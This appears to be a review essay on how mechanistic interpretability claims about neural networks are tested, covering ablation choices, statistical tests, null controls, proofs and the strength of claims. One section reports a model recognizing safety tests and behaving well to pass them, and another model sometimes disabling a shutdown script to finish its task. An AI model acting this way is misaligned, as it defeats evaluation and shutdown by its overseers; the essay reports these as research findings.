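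Allowing only simple translations, such as reading S along a few directions, prevents this, but a failed test could then mean that the network stores S in a more complicated way. A researcher can learn more by giving a rival algorithm an equally flexible translation. If b + c passes as easily as a + b, the test has not distinguished between them.

### Scores that change with the ablation method

Miller and colleagues compared seven earlier studies and found that no two used the same method. The studies differed, for example, in whether they ablated whole heads or single connections, what they replaced activations with, and whether they treated each token position separately.

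Miller and colleagues then scored the indirect-object circuit again with different methods. Ablating connections instead of heads raised the score considerably. Replacing activations with those from one other sentence, instead of with an average, lowered it, and so did ablating at every token position. Some combinations gave scores above 100 percent or below zero. The method they thought best matched the original claim gave a median well above 100 percent, which means the circuit usually gave the right name a larger margin over the wrong one than the whole model did.

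A circuit's score also depends on whether we average across prompts before or after calculating the share of the model's logit difference that the circuit recovers. Suppose the model's logit differences on two prompts are 4 and 1, and the circuit's are 3 and 2. If we average the differences first, the circuit recovers 100 percent. If we calculate the share for each prompt first, we get 75 and 200 percent, which average 137.5 percent. Wang's team averaged first, which gives lower scores for their circuit. The shares for individual prompts varied widely, so the circuit matched the model on average but not on many of the prompts.

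Some of these differences arise because different ablations measure different things. Miller and colleagues demonstrated this with tiny transformers whose weights come from a compiled program, so researchers know the correct algorithm. In one of them, a connection carries only the positions of the tokens. Setting its activation to zero destroys this information, so the connection seems necessary, but replacing the activation with one from another input leaves the positions unchanged and makes the connection seem unnecessary. When the researchers used the same kind of ablation to define the correct circuit and to search for it, three automatic search methods recovered it perfectly.

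Zero ablation in GPT-2 also tests how the model determines that a name should come next. Replacing activations with their averages over similar sentences does not test this, because the averages preserve that information. A faithfulness score of 87 percent is therefore ambiguous unless the paper states the type of ablation, the inputs and the averaging method.

### Formal hypothesis tests

In *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs* (2024), Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues applied three strict statistical tests to six published circuits. In the equivalence test, the circuit should outperform the full model on about half the inputs, within a range of 40 to 60 percent. In the independence test, the performance of the model with the circuit removed should be unrelated to that of the full model. In the minimality test, removing any of the circuit's connections should have a larger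 effect than removing a connection the researchers had added at random.

| Circuit | Equivalence | Independence | Minimality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two compiled circuits | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Continuing a repeated sequence | Fail | Pass | Pass |
| Completing Python documentation | Fail | Fail | Pass |
| Indirect object | Fail | Fail | Fail |
| Choosing a later year | Fail | Fail | Fail |

The compiled circuits show that a correct circuit can pass the tests. The researchers could remove about 20 percent of the connections in the indirect-object circuit, and about half of those in the circuit for choosing a later year, with little effect on faithfulness. This is consistent with the earlier minimality result, which concerned heads rather than connections and only required each head to matter under at least one condition.

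The failed circuits were still far from arbitrary when Shi and colleagues compared them with random circuits. The indirect-object circuit was significantly more faithful than random circuits 90 percent as large as the whole model. It captures something real about how GPT-2 small does the task, although it falls short of the ideal.

The equivalence test counts how often the circuit outperforms the model, but not by how much, so a circuit that is far too confident on half the inputs and not nearly confident enough on the rest would pass. Passing the equivalence or independence test means only that the researchers found no significant difference, which is more likely with less data. They did not measure how often these two tests miss a real difference.

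### Familiar and unfamiliar inputs

A simplified account can match a network on the data used to build it and fail on other data. This is one form of interpretability illusion, in which an explanation looks valid but does not reflect the network's computation.

In *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models*, Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues (2023) trained two-layer transformers on sequences of nested brackets to predict which of 20 bracket types should close next. They then simplified the vectors that determine where the second layer attends, either by keeping only their main dimensions or by sorting them into clusters.

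The simplified network, with only four dimensions, made nearly the same predictions as the original on familiar arrangements of brackets. On new arrangements, the original was still almost perfect, but the simplified network often made different predictions. The simplified vectors kept coarse information, such as whether a bracket's depth was odd or even, but lost finer detail that the original used in harder cases.

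In a different simplification, the researchers replaced the second layer's attention with a rule that attends only to the highest-scoring position. The simplified network matched the original except on brackets nested more deeply than any in training, where it was slightly more accurate. Someone who relied on it would have overestimated how well the original handles deep nesting.

Friedman and colleagues found a similar gap in four-layer transformers trained on Java code. Simplifying one attention head left 75 percent of the predictions for repeated words unchanged in Java, but as few as 61 percent in programming languages the network had not seen. They found no clear gap for Java code with deeper nesting, so not every change of input exposes the problem. The networks were small, and the researchers simplified one component at a time.

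Part of the explanation may be that the strongest patterns in a network's activations are not always the most important ones. *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more* (2024) describes a network that had learned an easy feature and a hard one. The network still identified the easy feature perfectly when the researchers kept only the two main dimensions of its activations, but it did no better than chance on the hard one until they kept at least four.

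### Finding the same circuit again

Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, examined whether automatic methods find the same circuit when the data change slightly. They used three standard tasks, including the indirect-object task, and three models with up to about a billion parameters. For each combination they created 100 new datasets by drawing prompts at random from the original one, with repeats allowed, and searched for a circuit each time. They compared circuits with the Jaccard index,

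J(A, B) = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|,

which is the number of connections in both circuits divided by the number in at least one.

The average index was 0.561, about what two circuits of 20 connections each would have if they shared 14. Part of the variation comes from the network itself, since a connection's effect differs from prompt to prompt even when computed exactly. In GPT-2 small, the standard deviation of this effect was often about half its mean. With a fast approximation that many researchers use, the standard deviation often exceeded the mean.

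The search settings mattered even more. For the task of choosing a later year, two settings produced circuits of 10 and 28 connections in an instruction-tuned version of Llama 3.2. The circuits shared only three connections (a Jaccard index of 0.086). Both disagreed with the full model on about 20 percent of prompts, so their faithfulness was no basis for preferring either one.

The results for the indirect-object task in the same model are harder to interpret because the circuits disagreed with the model on at least 69 percent of prompts. Instability among such poor circuits shows that the search failed but reveals little about how stable a good circuit would be.

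Méloux and colleagues tentatively suggest calling a circuit stable only if the average index is above 0.8 across at least 100 resampled datasets. They also note that instability does not prove that several circuits explain the behavior equally well (the identifiability problem), because some of it may come from small samples or crude approximations.

### Dead salmon and random networks

In 2009, neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. The standard analysis of the time found spots in the salmon's brain that seemed to respond, because the researchers had tested many spots without correcting for the number of tests.

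*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* recommends similar checks for neural networks, called null controls. A researcher runs the whole analysis on a system that can't contain the supposed mechanism, such as a network with random weights. The paper demonstrates this on a version of the language model BERT with random weights, using 300 sentences from film reviews. Some of the model's activations correlated with whether a review was positive, and a simple classifier trained on the activations could predict this to some extent.

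Correcting for the number of tests should remove the correlations. The classifier's success is less likely to be due to chance, because even a random network passes on some information about the words it receives. Suppose a classifier is right 85 percent of the time on a trained network, 75 percent on a random one, and 50 percent by guessing. Training then accounts for at most 10 of the 35 percentage points above chance.

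Sparse autoencoders also find seemingly interpretable features in transformers with random weights. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025) reports that automated interpretability scores do not distinguish these networks from trained ones. A high score is therefore weak evidence that the network learned the features, though the features found in a trained network may still be meaningful.

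Researchers can randomize the network to measure how much of a result comes from training it. They can instead randomize the autoencoder, as *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) does in its random baselines, to measure how much comes from training the autoencoder. They can also reset a single block of the network to find where a result arises, or use a partly trained copy to find when.

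Beating a random network is a weak test, as *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* acknowledges. Passing it shows that the method has detected something the network learned, but several incompatible explanations of what the network learned may all pass.

### Guarantees that survive repeated checking

Researchers often watch their results come in and stop when a score looks good, which makes the usual margins of error too small. If they fix the number of tests n in advance and each score lies between 0 and 1, the true average lies within

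√(log(2/δ) / 2n)

of the measured one with probability at least 1 − δ. For 2,000 tests and 95 percent confidence, this margin is 0.030. It no longer holds if the researchers keep checking and choose when to stop.

Asiaee addresses this with confidence sequences, ranges that remain valid however often researchers check the results. A simple version has a margin of 0.070 after 2,000 tests. Another version adapts to how much the scores vary, and its margin in experiments on GPT-2 small was about 0.005. Researchers may also test likely failures more often, if they correct for the extra tests. For example, if they try one kind of intervention five times as often as planned, each result from that kind counts a fifth as much.

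Asiaee applied this to indirect-object circuits of 3 to 13 heads. For each circuit, patching its original activations into a run on a corrupted prompt restored an average of about 96 or 97 percent of the original behavior. For the 13-head circuit, 102 tests were enough to establish that the average was at least 90 percent, and 357 were enough to establish at least 95 percent.

The circuit of only three name mover heads also passed the 90 percent threshold, after 110 tests. These heads write the answer, and their restored activations already contain what the rest of the network computed from the original prompt. The result is therefore strong evidence about the mechanism's last step but not about how the model identified the right name. Asiaee also counted any score above 100 percent as 100, which hides the overshooting that Miller's team found.

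The guarantee applies only to the interventions that the researchers specify. In a network that recognizes handwritten digits, Asiaee kept 256 of the 512 neurons in one layer and swapped some of their activations between images. The best reduced network agreed with the original 99 percent of the time when each neuron had a 10 percent chance of being swapped, but 69 percent of the time when the chance was 50 percent. Asiaee notes that a score can be estimated precisely and still not measure the right thing.

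### Comparing circuits between networks

In *Circuit Claims Depend on What Is Extracted and How It Is Compared*, Sheng and Fu (2026) trained transformers with about 416 million parameters to choose the next step in short logical proofs. They compared the circuits of an ordinary network with those of a network trained with 75 percent of its weights kept at zero. For each circuit, they listed the ten most prominent attention heads. The average Jaccard index was 0.666, about what two lists sharing eight heads would have.

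However, many heads had equal scores, and the program broke ties by list order, which favored the same heads in both networks. When Sheng and Fu broke ties at random, the index fell to 0.028, although the circuits and scores had not changed, so the high figure for heads came mostly from the tie-breaking rule. When they compared groups of connections instead, the overlap was 0.163, compared with 0.155 for random selection.

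Their results also show why a fixed stability threshold needs a null control. When they repeated the search on the same network, the groups of connections overlapped by 0.78 to 0.80, close to the threshold that Méloux's team proposed. But at 75 percent sparsity, random circuits of the same size overlapped by 0.75 to 0.77.

Sheng and Fu got clearer evidence by removing components from the sparse network. They removed those that belonged to circuits for multi-step proofs but not to the circuits for the individual steps. Accuracy on the five multi-step tasks fell from at least 97.5 percent to between 29.5 and 94 percent, while accuracy on the individual steps stayed at 99.5 percent or higher. This is evidence of what the components do in that network, whether or not another network has the same ones.

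### What a pass allows someone to say

| Test | What a pass supports | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| Faithfulness | With the rest ablated in the stated way, these parts reproduce the stated share of the behavior on these inputs | Whether the intact network also relies on other parts |
| Completeness | None of the removals tried exposed an important part outside the circuit | Removals that nobody tried |
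| Minimality | Each part matters under at least one tested condition | How much each part matters in normal use |
| Causal scrubbing | Information that the story treats as irrelevant has little effect on average performance | Effects that cancel out, and whether a more detailed story is true |
| Causal abstraction | The algorithm predicts the results of swaps, given a translation of stated flexibility | Whether a rival algorithm would do as well |
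| Unfamiliar inputs | The account also holds for these kinds of input | Other kinds of input |
| Resampling | The method finds a similar circuit in similar data | Whether that circuit is correct |
| Null control | The result is stronger than the method gives without the learned mechanism | Which learned mechanism is responsible |
| Confidence sequence | The average score exceeds a threshold for the stated inputs and interventions, with a known risk of error | Whether the score measures the right thing |

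By these standards, researchers can still say that the 26 heads carry much of the information GPT-2 small uses to choose between two names in sentences of this kind. The evidence for some heads' individual roles, such as copying by the name mover heads, is better than the evidence for the circuit as a whole. Later work does not support treating 87 percent as a fixed property of the circuit, and the original search for damaging sets had already shown that the circuit was incomplete.

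## Usefulness, explanatory virtues and proof as other standards

Researchers tested the indirect-object circuit by comparing their account's predictions with measurements. But a correct prediction may have no practical use, rival accounts can make the same predictions, and results on a sample of inputs provide little evidence about untested inputs. Researchers who care most about practical results therefore judge an account by its usefulness. Others try to choose between rival accounts by explanatory virtues such as simplicity, or want a proof that covers every input.

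### Beating a simple baseline

The argument for usefulness as a standard is that people often study networks to control, debug or monitor them. On this view, a good account should help with a task that someone can describe without mentioning interpretability. It should also help more than methods that take less effort, since almost any information about a network is of some help.

Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind applied this standard to sparse autoencoders in 2025. They had no list of a language model's true features to check a dictionary against, so they chose a task that a good dictionary should make easier, detecting harmful intent in prompts to Gemma 2 9B. If the latents match concepts that the model uses, a classifier built from a few latents should use the relevant concepts rather than accidental patterns and keep working on unfamiliar prompts.

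The team trained classifiers on 4,046 prompts and tested them on 3,850 from other datasets. Some test prompts contained unfamiliar jailbreaks, texts designed to make a model comply with requests it would normally refuse. Others only looked harmful, such as a request for synonyms of the key words in a dangerous question. The baseline was a linear probe, a classifier that takes a weighted sum of all the entries in an activation.

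The linear probe scored 0.999 on the unfamiliar prompts. The score is the probability that a classifier ranks a random harmful prompt above a random harmless one, so guessing gives 0.5. A classifier with a single latent could not fit the training examples. Classifiers with about 20 latents fitted them and worked on new prompts of the same kind, but did distinctly worse on the unfamiliar ones. Training the autoencoders further on chat data closed only about half the gap.

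Part of the problem was that the dictionary lost information. When the team trained linear probes on activations rebuilt from the dictionary, the score fell by less than 0.003 on familiar prompts but by 0.048 on unfamiliar ones. After the team trained the dictionary further on chat data, the drop on unfamiliar prompts was 0.039.

The latents did help the team debug its data. One of the latents that best separated the two kinds of training prompt did so by responding to question marks, since only the harmless prompts contained questions. Correcting such flaws probably helped the linear probe too, so the comparison was slightly unfair to the autoencoders. However, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, found that simpler methods could reveal similar flaws. In *Takeaways from our recent work on SAE probing*, they recall that promising results for autoencoders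 repeatedly disappeared once they found a strong baseline.

This is good evidence about whether to use current autoencoders for such jobs, but weaker evidence about whether their latents match the network's features. Smith and colleagues suggest reasons for the failure. The dictionary may lack the right latents or have learned them badly, in which case it misdescribes the network. But the failure may also have occurred because "harmful intent" is not a simple combination of the model's concepts, or because the dictionary represents accidental patterns just as well as relevant ones. In hindsight, the team was unsure whether even a perfect dictionary should have beaten the linear probe.

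### The pragmatic standard

Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (December 2025) recommends judging research by proxy tasks, which are measurable tasks on today's models that indicate progress toward a larger goal. This change in approach partly reflects disappointment with older goals. According to the interviewer Robert Wiblin, Neel Nanda now thinks the most ambitious vision of interpretability is probably dead.

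The team's main example comes from Anthropic's safety tests of Claude Sonnet 4.5. The rate of misaligned behavior had unexpectedly fallen to 0 percent because the model had become much better at recognizing tests and behaved well to pass them. Researchers identified a direction in the model's activations associated with being tested, and when they subtracted it, the rate rose to about 8 percent. The best direction came from a single pair of contrasting prompts, not from a sparse autoencoder. The researchers understood little about how the model recognized tests, but they knew enough to partly repair the evaluation.

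Researchers don't always need to look inside the model. In one experiment, Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes disabled a script that would have shut it down before it finished a set of math problems. Google DeepMind's team read the model's written reasoning and suspected it was confused about which instruction took priority. When they stated in the prompt that shutdown took priority, the model always complied.

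One objection to judging an account by its usefulness is that a false account can be useful. The μP rule for carrying learning rates to wider networks works well even though one of its assumptions fails for most of training. A true account can also be useless, such as a complete list of a network's weights, which would not help anyone find out why the model gave a deceptive answer.

Pragmatists can answer that they never meant usefulness to establish truth, and that a decent approximation is enough for many purposes. This is a fair defense of their research priorities, but it gives up usefulness as a standard of confirmation. They have a better reply for projects that aim at understanding, where Google DeepMind explains that the proxy task can be a falsifiable prediction. For example, if a model's refusals depend on a single direction, removing that direction should make the model comply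 with harmful requests. In another such task, one group of researchers trains a hidden goal into a model and a second group tries to find it.

This reply turns the pragmatic standard into a demand for predictions about things that matter outside interpretability. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) similarly connects usefulness and prediction by treating a model's explanation of its own answer as faithful if the explanation helps an observer predict the model's answers to related questions.

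Success at a task supports an account only as far as the task tests it severely. The Claude result is strong evidence that changing the direction changes the model's behavior, but weaker evidence that the direction represents being tested, since the change might have had side effects. The Google DeepMind team calls ruling these out a core difficulty. A proxy task can also be too easy. A lie detector that only catches a model writing "I should lie now" could score perfectly on a poor benchmark and still miss strategic deception.

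Critics also worry that the standard will stop researchers from finding deeper explanations. One commenter on *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* points out that Newton and Darwin could hardly have predicted the uses of their theories. *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap* argues that work will survive for beating a baseline rather than for producing understanding. The Google DeepMind team allows open-ended exploration but prefers to limit it to about two weeks before looking for a task to validate the results. The team reports that Jack Lindsey of Anthropic finds such tasks useful as a final check but not particularly helpful during the research. His approach seems better for research into mechanisms, because it may take time to derive a useful prediction from a correct idea.

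### Simplicity, unification and other virtues

Usefulness often can't show which of two rival accounts is true. In *Evaluating Explanations*, Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) begin with two incompatible accounts of networks that combine permutations. They look to the philosophy of science for properties that would help researchers choose between them.

They first set four conditions for an explanation to count as mechanistic interpretability. It must concern the network itself, refer to real entities inside it, trace a continuous causal chain to the behavior, and make predictions that could fail. Sorting prompts into clusters, for instance, may help predict a model's answers, but it does not identify what causes them. The predictions must be able to fail because no result can support an account that no result could count against.

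A companion paper, *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025), also separates behavioral from explanatory faithfulness. For example, one program might find the largest number in a list by sorting the list, and another by reading through it while remembering the largest number so far. The two programs always give the same output, so a description of either is behaviorally faithful to both, but it is explanatorily faithful only to the program whose intermediate steps it matches.

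Among accounts that meet the four conditions, Ayonrinde and Jaburi prefer those with more of the following virtues:

| Virtue | Meaning |
|---|---|
| Accuracy | The account gives a high probability to the data used to build it |
| Precision | Its predictions rule out many possible results |
| Co-explanation and unification | It connects several observations instead of treating each separately |
| Simplicity | It has few entities, a short description or a short program that generates it |
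| Fruitfulness | It gives a high probability to data that its authors did not have |
| Being hard to vary | No small change would improve its balance of accuracy and simplicity |
| Lawfulness | It appeals to general principles about networks |

They give most of these a mathematical definition. Co-explanation, for example, is

log [P(x₁, …, xₙ | E) / (P(x₁ | E) × … × P(xₙ | E))],

where E is the explanation and x₁ to xₙ are the observations. Suppose E implies that two abilities depend on the same attention head, so that damage to the network will destroy both or neither, with equal probability. Each loss has a probability of 0.5, and so does the loss of both. If the losses were independent, the probability of both would be 0.25. When both abilities disappear, the co-explanation is log₂(0.5/0.25), or 1 bit.

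A property that researchers prize in an account may be a reason to believe it, or only a reason to prefer working with it. Ayonrinde and Jaburi call any such property a "value" and reserve "virtue" for those that indicate truth. They think everything on their list is a virtue in this sense, and refer readers to the philosopher Samuel Schindler for a detailed defense.

The claim is easiest to accept for fruitfulness, which amounts to successful prediction. Accuracy also counts, but less than it may seem. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* reports that, in an experiment on artificial data with known features, three of four leading autoencoder designs accounted for about 71 percent of the variation but recovered only 7 to 9 percent of the true features.

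Precision and falsifiability do not by themselves make an account more probable. "The model counts brackets along a direction in layer 12" can't be more probable than "the model counts brackets along some direction", because the first claim implies the second. The precise claim is valuable because it is easier to prove wrong, so passing a test supports it more strongly.

Simplicity is harder to judge. Ayonrinde and Jaburi call an explanation hard to vary if no nearby explanation scores higher on

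log P(data | E) − k(E),

where k(E) is the explanation's complexity. This resembles Akaike's correction for overfitting. But even if simpler accounts often predict better, it does not follow that the mechanism inside a network is simple. In GPT-2 small, for example, a preference for simplicity would have favored the indirect-object circuit that omits the backup heads.

The verdict also depends on how researchers measure simplicity. In earlier work, Ayonrinde and others trained autoencoders to minimize the length of the whole description instead of the number of active latents, which avoided some unwanted feature splitting. When two measures favor different dictionaries, researchers need another reason to think one of them is a better guide to the network.

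There is a better case for treating unification as evidence. The attention heads that continue repeated sequences seem to help with many tasks, and each new task tests the claim about their role. But an account can also become more general by leaving out the disputed details. The abstract algorithm that McCracken and colleagues proposed for modular addition covers both the Clock and Pizza algorithms, so its breadth doesn't help decide which of them a network uses.

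Ayonrinde and Jaburi find circuit research weak on unification and general laws because researchers usually study each circuit separately. They also worry that dictionaries are too easy to vary, since some latents hardly affect the model's output and so act as free parameters. These are good reasons to change what researchers look for, but simplicity and lawfulness are reasons to believe a particular account only if there is separate evidence that trained networks tend to be simple or lawful in the relevant way.

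### Turning an explanation into a proof

In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) propose measuring an explanation by how much it helps prove something about the network. They trained 151 small transformers to output the largest of four whole numbers between 0 and 63. Each had one layer, with one attention head and no blocks of neurons. On average, the networks were right on 99.92 percent of the 64⁴ (about 16.8 million) possible inputs.

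According to the team, the head attends more to larger numbers and copies what it attends to. Raising a number by 1 multiplies the attention it receives by about 3.4. If the input contains 21 and three 20s, the 21 receives 3.4/(3.4 + 3), or about 53 percent of the attention, so the network should still output 21.

To turn an explanation into a proof, Gross and colleagues wrote programs that use a network's weights to calculate an accuracy the network is guaranteed to reach. Where the explanation leaves something open, the program uses the worst case, a method they call pessimal ablation. A good explanation leaves less open, so it should allow a shorter proof or a higher guaranteed accuracy.

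The simplest proof runs the network on every input and needs no explanation of how the network works. A shorter one relies on attention taking a weighted average. For the input (5, 9, 3, 7), a program can check sequences such as (5, 9, 5, 7) and (3, 9, 3, 7). If the network gets all the relevant simplified sequences right, it must also get the original right, roughly because a mixture of 5s and 3s can't do more harm than the worse of the two alone. Still shorter proofs use the finding that attention depends mainly on a number's size, which lets the program treat many small numbers together.

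| Proof | Approximate number of operations | Guaranteed accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Run every input | 2⁴⁷ (141 trillion) | 99.9% |
| Check sequences with at most three different numbers | 2²⁵ (34 million) | 95.3% |
| Also treat small numbers together | 2²¹ (2 million) | 70.2% |
| The same, without a trick for adding terms | 2²¹ (2 million) | 34.9% |

The trick in the last row shows how understanding a network can strengthen what we can prove about it. Suppose the network's margin in favor of the right answer is the sum of two terms, which are 0 and 10 for some inputs and 10 and 0 for the others. The margin is always 10, but a proof that takes the minimum of each term separately guarantees only 0. A researcher who knows what makes the second term vary can group the inputs accordingly, combine the terms within each group, and prove the full margin of 10.

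Gross and colleagues also compared networks while keeping the length of the proof fixed. Some proofs treat the attention scores as a single pattern that depends on the size of the numbers. The guarantee was usually higher for networks where this simplification was more accurate. In the type of proof with the clearest trend, its accuracy accounted for 41 percent of the variation in the guarantee.

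Proof has an advantage over sampling because its guarantee covers every input, not just the chosen prompts. A short proof with a high guarantee is also a severe test of an explanation. If the explanation were badly wrong about the weights, assuming the worst case for whatever it left out would usually make the guarantee low. A low guarantee is much less informative, because the same explanation yielded guarantees of 35 or 70 percent depending on the researchers' ingenuity. The guarantee by itself also concerns only the network's accuracy, and the proof with the highest guarantee used no understanding of the network.

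The method has so far worked only for small networks. Its main difficulty is that small errors accumulate. If a calculation contains 10,000 errors of size 1 with random signs, their total is typically about 100, but a worst-case proof must allow for 10,000. When the team approximated several of the network's matrices separately, the worst-case error was orders of magnitude larger than the actual one, and the guarantee became worthless. They suspect that there is often no short explanation of why such errors cancel. An account of a language model could therefore be right about the mechanism and still fail to yield a useful proof.

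Wu, Jaburi and colleagues later applied the method to the rival accounts of networks that combine shuffles. In May 2025, Ayonrinde and Jaburi still described proofs for much larger models as an open problem. Gross and colleagues suggest estimating how errors typically combine instead of assuming the worst case. That might work for larger networks, but the result would no longer be certain.

### Accounts that are false but "true enough"

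Even the explanation of the small networks that find the largest number is not strictly true. It implies that the order of the numbers does not affect attention, but each network has small terms that depend on position. When Gross and colleagues set these terms to zero, average accuracy went from 99.92 to 99.93 percent, so it would be odd to reject the explanation for leaving them out.

The philosopher Catherine Elgin argues that understanding often rests on what she calls felicitous falsehoods. *Understanding* (2026) describes these as idealizations and simplified models that are "true enough" for the purpose at hand. According to *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026), a felicitous falsehood increases understanding by revealing structure that a literally accurate description would hide.

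Sullivan (2024), in *SIDEs*, uses the same idea to answer critics who reject explanations of opaque models because such explanations must be partly wrong. The paper argues that scientists have never required explanations to be strictly true, so the task is to separate legitimate idealizations from deceptive explanations.

Sullivan, in *Do ML models represent their targets?*, applies a similar argument to networks that scientists use as models of the world. On this view, a model represents its target if people can use a suitable translation to draw true conclusions from it, however different the two look. Sullivan uses an example from the philosopher James Nguyen. A photograph of Barack Obama with its colors inverted looks less like him than the original, but someone who knows about the inversion can learn the same facts from it. Many of the networks scientists use also bear little resemblance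 to what they model. One that detects skin cancer, for example, works on resized images, which it receives as arrays of numbers.

Sullivan therefore proposes asking whether a model's idealizations fail, rather than how closely the model resembles its target, but leaves a full account of such failure to later work. Philosophers disagree about why falsehoods are acceptable. Michael Strevens thinks an idealization is harmless if it distorts only factors that make no difference to the phenomenon. Angela Potochnik holds that the falsehood itself plays an active part in understanding, while Insa Lawler holds that it helps people reach truths but is not part of what they understand.

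Strevens's condition is easy to test in a neural network, because researchers can remove or restore whatever an account leaves out. The position terms passed this test. The simplified bracket-matching networks passed it on familiar arrangements of brackets but not on new ones, so an account can be true enough for some inputs and misleading for others.

In *Reliability, Faithfulness, and the Limits of Post-hoc Explanations of Opaque Scientific Models*, Oh and Jin (2026) consider scientists who train a network to predict a phenomenon, explain the network, and then draw conclusions about the phenomenon. Even if the predictions and the explanation were perfect, the network might reach the right results in a different way from nature. Scientists can check the predictions against outcomes and the explanation against the network, but neither check examines how the phenomenon works.

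They conclude that such an explanation can't by itself support a how-actually claim about the world. It can support a how-possibly claim, which doesn't require strict truth, but only when combined with something external, such as established theory or an experiment on the phenomenon.

Their argument concerns claims about the world, but similar reasoning applies to claims about a network, since an explanation can reproduce the network's outputs through steps the network doesn't use. Researchers can at least compare the explanation's steps with the network's directly, although *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) warns that an explanation can be faithful by one measure and unfaithful by another.

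An unfaithful explanation can still suggest an experiment or predict a model's behavior on a limited range of inputs, but it is a poor guide to which part of the model to fix.

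## Matching the strength of a claim to its evidence

An experiment can support one claim about a network without supporting a stronger one. If a researcher can read the number of open brackets from a language model's activations, she can say that the activations contain this information. She can't yet say that the model uses it to decide when to close brackets, let alone that other models work the same way.

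### Five steps

Hu and colleagues propose principles for getting from an observation to a claim about a mechanism. They do not rank claims themselves, but the distinctions they draw make it possible to arrange five kinds of claim as a ladder, roughly from weakest to strongest:

| Claim | Example | Evidence needed |
|---|---|---|
| Information is present | Layer 12 contains the number of open brackets | A simple readout that works on new code, and works better than on an untrained network |
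| The network uses it | The model relies on this number to close brackets | An intervention that changes the number and has the expected effect on the output |
| A part plays a stated role | One attention head counts the open brackets | Interventions for which rival accounts of the head predict different results |
| The parts form a stated mechanism | The head counts, and later neurons use the count to decide when to stop closing brackets | Interventions on the connections between parts, with measurements of the values in between |
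| The mechanism recurs | Other models close brackets in the same way | The same tests on networks that played no part in developing the account |

Even the weakest claim can be wrong about which information is present. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) point out in *Position* that a feature's label depends on the examples researchers compare. If all the honest answers in a dataset are also formal, a direction that separates them from the dishonest ones might represent either honesty or formality. To tell which, researchers need examples in which honesty and formality vary separately.

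A model may not use all the information that can be read out from it. Hu and colleagues cite evidence that language models encode grammatical properties their training task did not require, and that a readout's accuracy does not necessarily reflect how much the information affects the model's behavior.

To establish a part's role, Hu and colleagues recommend stating the operation it supposedly performs, then working out which quantities should change after an intervention and which should not. Suppose one hypothesis is that an attention head counts open brackets, and another is that it tracks their types. Ablating the head should make the model write the wrong number of closing brackets under the first hypothesis, and the wrong kind, such as ")" instead of "]", under the second. Overall accuracy will fall under both, so measuring it alone can't distinguish them.

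A claim about a whole mechanism also implies that the parts depend on one another as described. If later neurons get the count from the head, blocking the connection between them should disrupt bracket closing about as much as ablating the head does.

Researchers who claim that a mechanism recurs have to specify what they think is the same in each case. Hu and colleagues cite studies in which the algorithm stayed fairly consistent across training, tasks and model sizes while the components implementing it changed. Similarly, sparse autoencoders trained separately on the same network can find different individual features that span much the same subspace.

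### Is it really a ladder?

Hu and colleagues give their principles no fixed order. They say a study can address any subset of the questions, and that the principles work better when researchers return to them repeatedly than when they treat them as a checklist. One reason is that a later result may show that the researchers were studying the wrong thing, such as a single neuron when the computation involves a large group. The first principle is therefore to treat the choice of what to study as a hypothesis.

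Recurrence across networks fits the ladder least well. Researchers found that many networks represent numbers as waves while still disagreeing about how those networks add. A mechanism can also be real in one model and absent from every other. It seems better to treat recurrence as a measure of how widely a claim applies, separate from the claim's strength for any one network.

In *A Statistical Framework for Mechanistic Claims in Neural Networks*, Bugaud would have researchers first derive a prediction from a proposed mechanism, register it in advance and test it blind on other models they had set aside. They would then intervene in controlled ways, checking whether larger changes have larger effects, and finally test the claim on unfamiliar data. This is a demanding standard for a general claim, but it is poorly suited to investigating why one particular model misbehaved.

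### How much depends on the measurement

At every step, the result may depend on how researchers measured it. *Explanation Multiplicity* (Mahale, 2026) tested how much this matters for the indirect-object task in GPT-2 small by varying seven choices, including the ablation method and the measure of success. Every option came from a published implementation. One search method crashed, leaving 15,840 combinations, of which 7,561 produced a circuit. A fixed program then turned each circuit into a short claim about its size and whether it lay mainly in early, middle or late layers.

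The probability that two randomly chosen combinations give different claims is

F = 1 − Σ nᵢ(nᵢ − 1) / [N(N − 1)],

where N is the number of combinations and nᵢ is the number that give claim i. If five of ten analyses say "early" and five say "late", F is 1 − 40/90, or about 0.56. Mahale's result was 0.73. Making everyone use the same measure of success reduced it only to 0.59.

The two most common claims were that the circuit is large and mainly in the early layers (41 percent) and that it is small and mainly in the late layers (28 percent). These could both be true, although Mahale says they contradict each other. The model detects the repeated name before it copies the other one, so a small circuit might contain only the copying heads while a larger one also includes much of the earlier detection. It is fairer to compare circuits of the same size and ignore what the claims say about size.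 Even then, 27 percent of pairs disagreed about which layers mattered most, compared with 38 percent for random circuits.

The search methods therefore detect something real, but one analysis with one set of choices is weak evidence for where a behavior is located. Mahale studied this problem because the EU's AI Act requires developers of high-risk systems to document the systems' general logic, and two competent analysts could submit incompatible accounts. The exact percentages may not generalize, because the study covers one model and one task, and the combinations that failed to produce a circuit were concentrated among certain measures of success.

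### Coding the language of 186 claims

Joshi and colleagues compared the wording of published claims with the methods behind them. They used a scale from the computer scientist Judea Pearl, who distinguishes three rungs of causal question. For a model that refuses harmful requests, they are:

- **Association:** do certain activations tend to accompany refusals?
- **Intervention:** does changing those activations change how often the model refuses?
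- **Counterfactual:** on a particular prompt where the model complied, would different activations have made it refuse?

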